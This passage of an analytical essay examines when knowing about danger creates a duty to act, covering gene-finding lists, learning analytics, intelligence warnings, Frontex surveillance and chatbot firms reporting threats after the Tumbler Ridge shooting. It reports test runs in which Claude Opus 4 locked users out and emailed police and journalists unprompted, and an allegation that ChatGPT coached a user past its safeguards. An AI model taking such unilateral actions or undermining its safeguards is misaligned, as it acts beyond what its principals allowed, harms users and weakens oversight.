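Two of these decisions show what the group looks for. It rejected *RUNX1*, although one study had found blood cancers in 62 per cent of affected families. Nobody knew how often carriers in the general population fall ill, and there was little evidence that regular blood tests would help them. It accepted *ABCD1*, which can cause a fatal brain disease in boys, because treatment works best in the early stages and doctors can easily miss them. The group had rejected it for an earlier version, partly because newborn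 screening already covered it. But some states do not screen for it, and older children were born before screening began. Laboratories should still not report a single faulty copy in a girl or woman, since it seldom leads to a treatable disease.

Sequencing machines could read *ABCD1* in 2013 as well as they can today. The list grew because doctors learned more about what variants do and how to treat the resulting diseases, and because the group voted to add genes. It still covers only about 0.4 per cent of protein-coding genes. In the opening section's notation, sequencing greatly enlarged *K*, the set of people a laboratory could know to be in danger, but the College adds a gene only if its carriers also belong to *H*, the set of people someone can help.

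The College's list is a recommendation to clinicians, who may ignore it. *Incidental Findings in Study Participants*, a 2022 review, found no equivalent policy for researchers. *Ethical framework for the detection, management and communication of incidental findings* reports interviews with people who run medical imaging studies, many of whom denied any responsibility to look. The director of one biobank said that an alert researcher would notice a problem, "but you can't blame him if he's not alert". Some research centres had nevertheless heard from participants or relatives after a participant fell ill.

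The number of findings is much clearer than the number of people they help. *Perspectives and experiences of researchers regarding feedback of incidental genomic research findings* cites rates of 0.9 to 8.8 per cent in some populations, so sequencing 10,000 people might produce 90 to 880 findings. But Lee and colleagues warn that carriers without symptoms or a family history probably fall ill less often than published figures suggest. The estimated prevalence of the *ABCD1* disease rose from 1 in 14,000 people to 1 in 4,000 after newborn screening began. Doctors may have missed many cases before, or screening may now be identifying children who would never have become ill.

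In 2013, the same year as the American list, the European Society of Human Genetics recommended nearly the opposite policy for the same technology. It advised clinicians to use targeted tests where possible, or to filter genome data down to the relevant genes, to avoid unsolicited findings and findings that nobody could interpret.

### Students whom software expects to fail

Universities that teach online can record when students log in, what they read and whether they hand in their work. Since about 2011, the field of *learning analytics* has used such records to study and improve learning, and its software can estimate which students are likely to fail or drop out. Failing a course is seldom as serious as the dangers that trigger a duty of easy rescue. But universities already have a duty to support their students, so if knowing about a problem ever creates obligations, it should do so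 here.

*Ethics and Learning Analytics* (Prinsloo and Slade, 2017) describes the field as a moral practice that should consider what is "morally necessary" as well as what is effective. One of its principles is that higher education must use its data. A university with that duty must look for students in trouble as well as act on the warnings it happens to receive. According to *New Vistas on Responsible Learning Analytics* (Cerratto Pargman, McGrath and colleagues, 2023), Prinsloo and Slade base the obligation to act on the "fiduciary duty of higher education" (its duty to act in students' interests) and on the unequal power between universities and students. On this view, the obligation comes from the university's role, and the predictions only make it more specific.

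Universities have paid more attention to handling data properly than to acting on it. Cerratto Pargman and colleagues found that most ethical guidance in the field concerns privacy, consent and transparency, and less of it concerns the duty to act. Britain's Open University, a distance-learning university, adopted one of the best-known policies in 2014 after consulting 50 students over three weeks. The policy treats students as active participants and requires predictions and interventions to be sound and free of bias. The students worried most about whether they could refuse to take part, which the policy did not address.

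For failing students, no professional body has drawn up anything like the gene list. Each university decides which scores should produce an alert, who sees it and what happens next. According to a legal analysis reported by Prinsloo and Slade, algorithms may at most draw staff's attention to a student, and a university that buys its software keeps the final responsibility for decisions.

The shortage of staff and money matters more than the shortage of warnings. Prinsloo and Slade call the resulting problem *educational triage*, after the practice of sorting patients when there are too few doctors. Suppose software flags 2,000 students and the support staff can telephone 500. Calling the students most likely to fail may not do the most good. If a call would reduce one student's chance of failing from 90 to 85 per cent, and another's from 50 to 30, calling the second student does four times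 as much good. The staff therefore need to know how much a call would help each student, which they could not learn even from software that predicted failure perfectly.

The evidence that alerts lead to effective help is weak. Purdue University ran a well-known early system, Course Signals, which showed students a green, yellow or red light according to how they were doing. Purdue reported that students who took at least two courses with the system were much more likely to stay enrolled. In 2013 Michael Caulfield and Alfred Essa pointed out that the causation could run the other way, since students who stay longer take more courses and so encounter the system more often. Essa showed in a simulation that the same pattern would appear even if the lights had no effect.

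An alert also does nothing unless somebody acts on it. Olney, Walker and colleagues studied how 30 Open University tutors who had such a system worked (*Are We Living in LA (P)LA Land?*, 2021). Christothea Herodotou and colleagues (2019) found that students at the same university did better when their tutors used the system's predictions, though tutors who often check a dashboard may be the ones who would have helped most without it. Universities can now identify far more struggling students than before, but nobody has shown that they help many more of them.

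### Warning the target of a planned killing

Intelligence agencies sometimes learn that somebody intends to kill a person who is unaware of the danger. *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, describes what American agencies must do in such cases. A directive issued in July 2015 by James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, applies when an agency obtains "credible and specific information" that somebody will soon be deliberately killed, seriously hurt or kidnapped. The agency must then warn either the target or whoever is responsible for protecting them.

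This is close to a duty of easy rescue triggered by knowledge. It covers foreigners as well as Americans, so it doesn't depend on a special relationship between the agency and the victim. It doesn't require an agency to search for threats or to piece together the information it already holds. It lets an agency stay silent if a warning would unduly endanger American personnel, intelligence sources and methods, or operations, much as the duty of easy rescue excuses people from great sacrifices. An agency can sometimes protect a source by warning the victim anonymously.

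Other exceptions fit the usual duty of easy rescue less well. An agency need not warn someone who already knows of the specific threat, which makes sense, but it may also withhold a warning if it reasonably believes that the victim is a terrorist, a drug trafficker or involved in violent crime. The duty of easy rescue has no such exception, since a passer-by should pull a drug dealer out of a pond. As FAS explains, the United States government may itself be the source of the threat, through combat or covert killings, and it would not be expected to warn people it was trying to kill.

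Clapper's directive formalised a decades-old practice. FAS describes a case from 1995, when Rick Francona, a former intelligence officer, was in northern Iraq with a CIA team. The team learned that Iran's Revolutionary Guards planned to kill an American living there because of his missionary work. The team members, heavily armed, knocked on the man's door and said they were from the State Department.

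The intelligence agencies seem to have accepted their duty to warn voluntarily, for moral or practical reasons. FAS found no precedent or statute that would have compelled them to, whereas psychiatrists' duty to warn people whom a patient threatens comes from court decisions. Congress has since added requirements for agencies that Clapper's directive covers. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements with Respect to Duty to Warn Former Senior Officials*, an agency that warns someone in the United States must immediately tell the director of the FBI, who must keep a record. The agency must also tell the person's federal protectors, if there are any. Congress explained that it was gravely concerned about lethal plots, principally by Iran, against former American officials and others. The statute doesn't change how an agency decides whether it has a duty to warn, which still depends on the procedures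 under Clapper's directive.

Outsiders can hardly tell whether the agencies follow the rule. On 2 October 2018, Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, who had been living in the United States, inside the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. The Washington Post reported afterward that American intelligence had intercepted Saudi officials discussing a plan to capture him. Since the directive covers kidnapping, an agency that had credible and specific information about such a plan should have warned him unless an exception applied. A State Department spokesman said the United States had no advance knowledge of his disappearance.

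The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, sued for the relevant records. The documents it obtained include an internal State Department guide to the duty, which the institute's *DOS Wiki* (2018) dates to five weeks before the killing. The guide covers who must be warned, which threats count and agencies' power to waive the duty, but the government withheld the passages that presumably explain when they may do so. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed the intelligence agencies to refuse to say whether they had any records about warning Khashoggi. Perhaps no agency knew enough to have to warn him, or one did and waived the duty.

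The same secrecy hides how many people the agencies have warned, so we cannot check whether the number has risen with their power to intercept and interpret messages. The rule's wording suggests that it should, because any additional plot that meets the standard creates a duty to warn without a new decision by the director.

### Boats that aircraft can see but not rescue

The EU's border agency, Frontex, uses aircraft and drones to look for migrants crossing the Mediterranean, often in overcrowded and unseaworthy boats. Aircraft crews can spot people in distress but cannot take them aboard, so nearly every rescue depends on whom the crew tells. The most a crew can do directly is drop a life raft, which they did in only three incidents in 2025 and early 2026, according to slides that Frontex (2026) presented to other rescue organisations.

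Frontex has two main ways of reporting a boat in danger. It routinely informs the rescue coordination centres of the coastal states, which in the central Mediterranean are Italy, Malta, Tunisia and, since 2018, Libya (Monroy 2026, *Frontex withholds details about people in distress*). If the crew thinks a boat is in immediate danger, it also broadcasts a *mayday relay*, an emergency call that all nearby ships can hear. Maritime law obliges a ship's master who receives the call to help if he can. The crew therefore decides, by sending a mayday or not, whether everyone in the area acquires a duty to rescue or only a few officials on land do.

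| Flights in the Mediterranean and nearby waters | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sightings | 851 | 195 |
| People involved | 38,725 | 7,465 |
| Mayday relays | 222 | 60 |

Frontex sent about one mayday relay for every four sightings in 2025, and slightly more per sighting in early 2026. These figures cover both its own surveillance flights and those in its joint operations with member states.

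The threshold of immediate danger mattered most in the case of the *Adriana*, a fishing boat that sank off Greece in June 2023, killing several hundred people. A Frontex plane had flown over it for ten minutes the day before. The Maritime Executive's *EU Ombudsman calls for reforms in EU coast guard* reports that Frontex sent Italy and Greece video of the boat and pointed out that it was overcrowded, with no lifejackets visible. But Frontex judged that the boat was not in immediate danger, believed that Greece was handling the situation, and sent no mayday.

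Frontex then offered Greece further aerial surveillance four times and got no answer, according to RTÉ. It could not return without Greek permission, and its drone arrived only after the boat had sunk. An inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, found that Frontex had no internal guidelines on when to send a mayday. A lower threshold for sending one might have changed the outcome. Better cameras probably would not have, because the Frontex crew had already seen nearly everything that made the voyage dangerous.

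Hans Leijtens, Frontex's director, rejected parts of the Ombudsman's criticism. "We are not the European Search and Rescue Agency", he told reporters, according to Nordot. The agency's slides similarly describe its rescue role as technical and operational support within its own operations, with member states responsible for coordination.

The other dispute is about Libya. In July 2025 aircraft working for Frontex found two boats, with about 40 and 75 people aboard. Mayday relays gave the boats' positions but not their course or speed. The crew of a plane belonging to Sea-Watch, a German rescue charity, asked for the missing details both times and got no reply. Two charity ships set out, but the Libyan coast guard reached both boats first and took the people back to Libya. Monroy thinks Frontex probably gave the Libyans the details it left out of the public calls.

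Frontex told a member of the European Parliament that its mayday calls include course and speed whenever it can determine them reliably. When Monroy asked about the two incidents, it replied that international rules did not require those details and that it could not check what had happened because it does not record its radio calls. Frontex argues that giving information only to state coordination centres prevents "confusion, duplication, or unsafe responses", and that a needless mayday can draw rescuers away from real emergencies.

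The charge that Frontex favoured the Libyans in those two cases therefore remains unproved. Frontex is also not the only source of incomplete messages. Sea-Watch's *Factsheet January June 2026* (2026) reports misleading or incomplete calls from stations that nobody could identify, including one in February 2026 that gave a boat's position only once.

No one disputes that Frontex regularly informs Libya. Monroy (2026), in *Sea-Watch recovers drowned people in the Mediterranean and criticises EU*, reports from the agency's own figures that it sent 484 notices to the coordination centre in Tripoli in 2025, almost twice as many as the year before and more than twice its mayday relays in all areas combined. In September 2026, Sea-Watch published a recording in which a Frontex drone pilot confirms having given the Libyan coast guard an inflatable boat's position. A Libyan patrol took the boat's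 roughly 65 passengers back to Libya. Fayol and Harari (2026), in *Refoulement des migrants vers la Libye*, calculate from an EU naval operation's internal documents that Frontex left the "rescue" of more than 23,500 people to Libyan forces between 2019 and 2024.

Whether these people received help depends on what threatened them. A Libyan patrol boat may save them from drowning, but a United Nations report in February 2026 called for a halt to interceptions and returns until Libya protects migrants' human rights. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Search and rescue operations in the Central Mediterranean and fundamental rights* (2026) describes the risk of persecution, torture or other serious harm in Libya as particularly high. The previous section treated a warning as the least intrusive kind of rescue because it left the people in danger free to decide what to do. That reason doesn't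 apply here, because the warning goes to somebody else, who then takes them where they don't want to go.

Frontex's own fundamental rights officer proposed alerting charity ships near a boat as well as the authorities. Human Rights Watch later delivered a petition for similar action with almost 18,000 signatures, according to Arab News' *EU border agency must use aerial surveillance to save lives*. The charities have since told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that they increasingly receive alerts from Frontex.

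Aerial detection sometimes leads directly to a rescue. Cretalive's *Το drone της Frontex εντόπισε τους 29 μετανάστες στη θάλασσα* (2026) reports that a Frontex drone found 29 people off the Greek island of Gavdos in June 2026 and that rescuers reached them. The overall effect is harder to judge, because nobody knows how many more people would have drowned without the aircraft. Libyan forces intercepted 27,000 people in 2025, up from 21,800 in 2024. At least 1,430 people died or went missing in the Mediterranean in the first half of 2026, although fewer migrants were reaching Europe.

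### Open triggers, closed lists and ways to limit a duty

Better detection did not by itself lead any of these institutions to accept a larger duty, because someone still had to decide what would count as a reason to act. The genome data came years before most additions to the gene list, and a crew above the *Adriana* could see the danger without treating it as an emergency.

After that decision, whether duties grow with the ability to detect danger depends on how open-ended the duty's trigger is. The College's list names 84 genes, so a laboratory that buys a better sequencing machine owes its patients no report about any other gene until the College adds it. The intelligence directive sets a general standard, so an agency that uncovers twice as many credible and specific plots acquires about twice as many duties to warn, apart from any it waives. The expansion argument describes this growth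 well, but someone must first adopt the standard, and officials can slow the growth by interpreting words such as "credible" or "immediate" strictly.

An institution that wants fewer duties can also arrange to learn of fewer dangers, as the European geneticists did by recommending targeted tests, or give up the means of helping. In March 2019 EU governments suspended the use of ships in Operation Sophia, their naval mission off Libya, and strengthened its air surveillance. The mission kept spotting boats in distress but could no longer take anyone aboard.

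The earlier test, whether an institution would have made the same choice if knowing about danger created no duties, gives different results for these two choices. The geneticists probably would have, since targeted tests spare patients much worry over results that nobody can interpret. The EU governments probably would not have, since they suspended the ships to avoid the consequences of rescue, having failed to agree on which countries should take in the people the ships rescued.

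Detection can still put pressure on an institution to accept more duties, because it leaves evidence that others can use to question what the institution knew and did. The European Ombudsman could question Frontex's judgement about the *Adriana* because a plane had filmed the boat. The Knight Institute could ask what the agencies knew about Khashoggi because they might have intercepted the plan. The Ombudsman could not order Frontex to change its practice, but she asked it to adopt and publish guidelines on mayday relays, which would make it harder for a crew that sees a boat like the *Adriana* not to send one.

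## Chatbot companies that find threats in users' conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses and quarrels, and occasionally about plans to kill someone. A chatbot has to interpret these messages to answer them, just as the translation service had to understand the husband's threat, and the companies that run chatbots also scan conversations for breaches of their rules. Because these companies learn of dangers through their ordinary work, they resemble the agent in the expansion argument more closely than laboratories or border agencies do. In the best-documented case, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, closed the account of a user who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

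### From the flagged account to the shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff reviewed the conversations, and the company closed the account without telling the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. At the local secondary school she killed five students and an educational assistant, injured about two dozen other people, and then killed herself. OpenAI says it did not know about the second account until after the shooting (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

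OpenAI accepts that it closed the first account and did not report it. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as quoted in NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026).

The two sides disagree about what the staff concluded. The victims and their families say that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. OpenAI has said that the account did not show the credible and imminent planning it required for a police report. Both statements could be true, since a threat can be credible without being imminent. The investigators may have believed that people were in danger, and the company may have correctly judged that the danger did not meet its threshold for a report.

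They also disagree about who made the decision. According to lawsuits filed in September, OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. Kwon added that the investigators report to him. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. No court has yet decided which account is right.

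### What each part of the company knew

The automated system had the least knowledge. According to one complaint, it flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", but a thriller writer might trigger the same label, so the flag was only grounds for suspicion. The information company's program left its warnings in a file nobody opened, whereas OpenAI's system passed the flag to people whose job was to assess it.

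If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers believed that real people were in danger, which is the conclusion premise 1 requires. Even if OpenAI is right, they had at least a serious suspicion. In the furnace case, a clerk with a serious suspicion could check it by telephoning the resident. OpenAI's reviewers could not visit a teenager's home in Canada, and writing to her would have alerted her to their concern. In practice they could check only by asking the police to do it, so checking and reporting were nearly the same act. They therefore had to decide whether to take an intrusive step before they could find out whether it was justified.

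The managers knew whatever the reviewers told them. A single team had read the conversations, so the case hardly raises the difficulty courts have had with organisations whose employees each know only part of the relevant information. If OpenAI failed in June 2025, it failed to act on a conclusion or suspicion it already had, and better inference would not necessarily have helped.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI says in its defence that ChatGPT itself refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs could also use these figures to argue that the software had detected that something was wrong. But a model can refuse a request for breaking the rules without predicting that the user will shoot anyone, so a persistent novelist could also get many refusals.

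OpenAI says that in autumn 2025, after several cautious replies, Van Rootselaar complained about the new version of ChatGPT and said she would use another AI tool, and that her use then fell by more than 90 per cent. OpenAI had closed her first account months earlier, so some of these exchanges must have taken place on the second. The model was replying cautiously to someone the company had already removed, and apparently no member of staff knew. If an organisation knows only what would normally reach someone who can help, OpenAI may have known of a danger in June but probably did not in the autumn. A cleverer chatbot would not have changed this unless it could alert staff.

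### The fear of setting a precedent

One complaint alleges that OpenAI feared it would have to report every user like Van Rootselaar if it reported her. This is the expansion argument, made by a party with an interest in rejecting its conclusion. If OpenAI's managers did reason this way, they denied a duty to report her because it would imply a duty to report a great many others.

The first half of this reasoning is sound. If two users are alike in every way that matters, a company that ought to report one ought to report the other. But the number of similar cases doesn't by itself cancel the duty in any of them, as Koplin and colleagues argued about the walker who finds a tenth toddler in a pond. The number matters only if the reports together would impose too great a burden on someone.

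The burden would depend on how many such users there are. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Plans to attack other people are probably much rarer.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 accounts a year look as worrying as Van Rootselaar's did, and that an investigator needs one working day to prepare each report. About 23 full-time investigators could prepare them all. OpenAI could afford many times that number, so the limit on how much a rescuer must sacrifice does not excuse it from reporting.

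The burden on other people is a better objection. If 50 of the 5,000 would otherwise attack somebody, the police would also receive the names of 4,950 people who would not. Some of them would be in a crisis and might welcome help. Others would be writing fiction or venting their anger, and might find armed officers at the door. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how the police respond. The same report could lead to a quiet conversation with the family or to a raid, and the chatbot company does not control which.

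The precedent also need not be as wide as the managers supposedly feared. A company that reports one user for a stated reason commits itself only to reporting others to whom that reason applies. If OpenAI had reported Van Rootselaar because trained staff judged that she was a credible threat to real people, it would have committed itself to reporting other users whom its staff judged to be such a threat, but not everyone whose messages mention a gun.

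### The thresholds that companies use

In August 2025, two months after it closed the account, OpenAI explained in a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that software sends conversations about harming others to a small team of reviewers. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI "may" refer the case to the police. It was not referring cases of self-harm, to protect users' privacy. By April 2026, NPR reported, OpenAI was saying more firmly that it does notify the police when a conversation points to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

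The word "imminent" excludes many dangers that a company could warn about. Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after OpenAI flagged her account. Even if its staff had been certain in June 2025 of when and where she would attack, they could still have said that the danger was not imminent. The requirement makes sense for a passer-by, who can leave a distant danger for others to discover and deal with. It makes less sense when others might never discover the danger and an early warning would give the police more time. The policy has a separate test for credibility, which already covers one reason a company might want the requirement, that most violent talk doesn't lead to violence.

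Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, referred several users to the police in 2026. In a case reported in October, its human reviewers passed on a conversation in which a woman in Florida allegedly threatened to "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office and later mentioned getting a new gun. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that deputies arrested the woman at home, and Wilkins (2026) adds in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that she faces a second-degree felony charge. By the technology site Tom's Hardware's count, cited in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), this was at least the third Claude conversation to reach the police since August.

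In another case, Anthropic gave the FBI the messages and personal data of a man in South Korea who had threatened its headquarters. Local police visited him but found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) counts at least nine police reports by Anthropic that year over threats to its staff and offices, five of them about conversations with Claude. The company handed over users' identifying information even when its security staff doubted the threats were credible.

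Most of these reports are weak evidence about a duty to rescue strangers. People who receive threats may call the police for their own protection, and an employer has a particular duty to protect its staff. Only the Florida case clearly involved a danger to people unconnected with the company. The other reports are still relevant, because a company that reports doubtful threats against its own offices cannot easily argue that equally doubtful threats against a school are too uncertain to report.

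Brinsa (2026) complains in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic made two police referrals within six weeks without publishing a threshold for either. Users do not know what would lead to a report, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company applies the same standard to everyone. OpenAI's published sentence is more informative, though its staff must still interpret "credible" and "imminent."

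Individual cases also say little about how often referrals are wrong. An arrest makes the news, while a visit that finds nothing may never come to light, so the known cases probably make referrals look more accurate than they are. Even the visit in South Korea does not prove that the report was a mistake, since a man can mean a threat before he has acquired any weapons. A useful estimate would require at least four figures from each company:

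- how many accounts its software flagged
- how many of those its staff reviewed
- how many they reported
- how many of the reported users turned out to have been dangerous

An estimate of the attacks the company missed would also help, because a company can make its referrals look precise by reporting only the most obvious cases.

### What the lawsuits ask the courts to decide

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco in April 2026. Thirty more people who were present at the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed its own suit on 21 September, seeking damages and an order requiring OpenAI to change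 how it handles conversations that could lead to violence.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. In a filing quoted in Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026), the company said the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. Those institutions also matter to the moral question, because a report to the police would have saved lives only if the police had been able to act on it.

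The company also argues that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. It filed its motion to dismiss the lawsuit some weeks before the unredacted text became public on 7 December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep all of Van Rootselaar's conversations secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of advice about making explosives and other weapons.

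In its motion, OpenAI denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a "readily identifiable person". That duty goes back to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist had the campus police detain him, but they soon let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her in 1969. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises such a danger, or should recognise it by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

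Four years later, the same court limited the duty in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*. The county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in the neighbourhood if he got out, but had not said which child. Within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The court found that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because the boy was not an identifiable target and general warnings to parents would have done little good.

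The distinction between identified and statistical victims can matter less when the danger comes from a person who can be identified. OpenAI may have been unable to say which children were at risk, but it knew which account the threat came from, and the police could have protected all the possible victims by dealing with one person. A duty to warn victims can reasonably require that they be identifiable, since somebody has to know whom to warn. That requirement is much less relevant to a duty to tell the police about the person making the threat.

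OpenAI faces a similar lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Under the second defence, OpenAI would have had no such duty even if it had known. The flag and the review in June 2025 make the first defence much harder to use in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

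### What statutes and prosecutors require or request

Several laws permit a company to report a threat without requiring it to. The American Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers to disclose users' messages but makes an exception for emergencies, though Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Canada's federal privacy law for businesses also has an emergency exception. Privacy law is therefore a poor excuse for not reporting a real emergency, although a company might hesitate over a threat that is serious but not urgent.

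Other laws, including the American child abuse reporting law and the EU's Digital Services Act, impose duties that arise in different circumstances. The EU duty applies to companies that host other people's content, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's stored conversations count as hosted content. A California law in force since January 2026 covers "companion" chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs. Their operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and must direct those users to a crisis service. An operator can do this without telling anyone else about the danger.

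| Rule | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy, April 2026 | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | The company notifies the police |
| Stored Communications Act, US | Good-faith belief that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | A provider may tell the authorities |
| Federal privacy law, Canada | Emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security | A business may tell whoever needs to know |
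| Child abuse reporting law, US | Actual knowledge of an apparent offence | A provider must report it |
| Digital Services Act, EU | Suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety | A hosting company must inform the authorities |
| Companion chatbot law, California | User expresses suicidal thoughts | The operator must refer the user to a crisis service |

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants laws that make companies report violent threats. He thinks Tumbler Ridge showed the danger of letting them regulate themselves. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, is sceptical of such measures. He told NPR that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear, that overly strict rules could make chatbots less useful to people who need them, and that the lawsuits are really attempts to regulate speech. A reporting law could also backfire if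 people with violent thoughts stopped confiding in chatbots that might have urged them to get help.

On 3 December 2026 Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, a group of 21 American prosecutors, wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to ask for voluntary changes (ABC News, *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, 2026). The group wants chatbots to refuse help with illegal guns, and to switch to a crisis procedure when a user shows both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent. It doesn't want users to be able to end that procedure by saying they were only role-playing. It also wants staff to review high-risk conversations about firearms, and companies to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams.

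The request for human review goes beyond a duty to act on known dangers, because it would require companies to look for dangers they do not yet know about. But the search would cover only conversations that software has already marked as high-risk.

The prosecutors also complain that OpenAI has no mandatory policy to alert the police when users indicate a plan to harm others. OpenAI's statement that it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks does not fully answer this complaint. A user can have a plan that poses neither an imminent nor a credible risk, and a company can change its own policy at any time.

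### What a model may do on its own

So far, people have decided whether to call the police. A chatbot with access to email or a telephone could contact them itself, and some models have tried. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a report on the model's behaviour before release, describes tests in which the company gave the model such tools and told it to act boldly. The model sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police when it found apparent evidence of serious wrongdoing. That evidence was made up for the test, so a model in public use that behaved this way could also act on false evidence.

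Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave, distinguishes causing harm from failing to prevent it. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should take special responsibility for not causing harm itself, but its role puts many limits on intervening in harms it has not been asked to address. Claude may raise concerns or refuse to continue, and it should direct people to emergency services when life is at risk. For now, though, it should basically rule out reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation.

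The company gives three reasons for this last rule: Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling reports that an AI system makes on its own initiative. The constitution adds that Claude often lacks a human professional's ability to verify what people say, take time to investigate or consult a colleague. Some users also work hard to deceive it, and copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If a model wrongly called the police in one conversation in 100,000, and people held a billion conversations with it a day, it would make 10,000 mistaken calls daily.

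OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, similarly says that a model that encounters an imminent risk to someone's life should consider narrow steps, such as warning a user who is about to mix dangerous cleaning products, but should not take on a wider responsibility for preventing harm. A 2025 version also forbids models from adopting for themselves the goal of enforcing law or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

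An obvious objection to Anthropic's rule is that a decent person in the same position would sometimes report the threat. Anthropic acknowledges that the rule can depart from what an exemplary professional would do. The rule is least satisfactory when a user plans to kill other people, because the chatbot can speak only to the would-be killer. When a user is suicidal, it can at least urge the person at risk to seek help.

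Better inference would weaken some of Anthropic's reasons but not others. Models with better judgement would make fewer mistakes, and the words "for now" suggest that Anthropic might relax its rule for them. But users could still lie to them. *Swatting*, in which someone makes a false report to send armed police to another person's home, would become easier if a convincing story told to a chatbot were enough to bring the police. Better reasoning also would not give the police a way to question a model or hold it responsible for a false report.

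A model could also alert a person at the company instead of the police. The constitution allows Claude to use a reporting channel when someone with the authority has set one up for that kind of concern. Reviewers could then check other conversations, consult specialists and take responsibility for the decision. An alert would have mattered in autumn 2025 if ChatGPT had recognised a danger on Van Rootselaar's second account, because the company says its staff did not know the account existed. Such alerts would also give the company many more warnings to act on, and people would read more of users' private conversations.

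### Why the company is not simply a bystander

The plaintiffs say that OpenAI, unlike a bystander to a drowning, helped to create the danger. They accuse it of aiding and abetting the shooting and of selling a defective product. In one complaint, they say that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, "was built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to get round its own safeguards, praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed, and advised her on improving it. OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively.

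If the accusations are true, the duty of easy rescue is a poor guide to what OpenAI owed. Someone who contributes to a danger must usually do more to avert it than a stranger must, and cannot refuse just because helping would take more than a small sacrifice. A manufacturer also has to look for dangers in its own product, even if no one has a general duty to search for danger. According to Judge Corley, a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". That issue concerns how a company treats a vulnerable customer rather than what it owes to strangers in a school.

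To isolate the question of rescue, suppose a landlord finds a tenant's diary while repairing a pipe. It contains everything Van Rootselaar wrote to ChatGPT before June 2025, and none of the replies. The landlord has given her no advice and sold her nothing that could help her attack anyone. If he becomes convinced she is a danger to real people, it seems clear that he should call the police, even though he cannot name a victim or a date. If he merely finds the diary disturbing, the answer is less clear, and he might reasonably first talk to someone who knows her.

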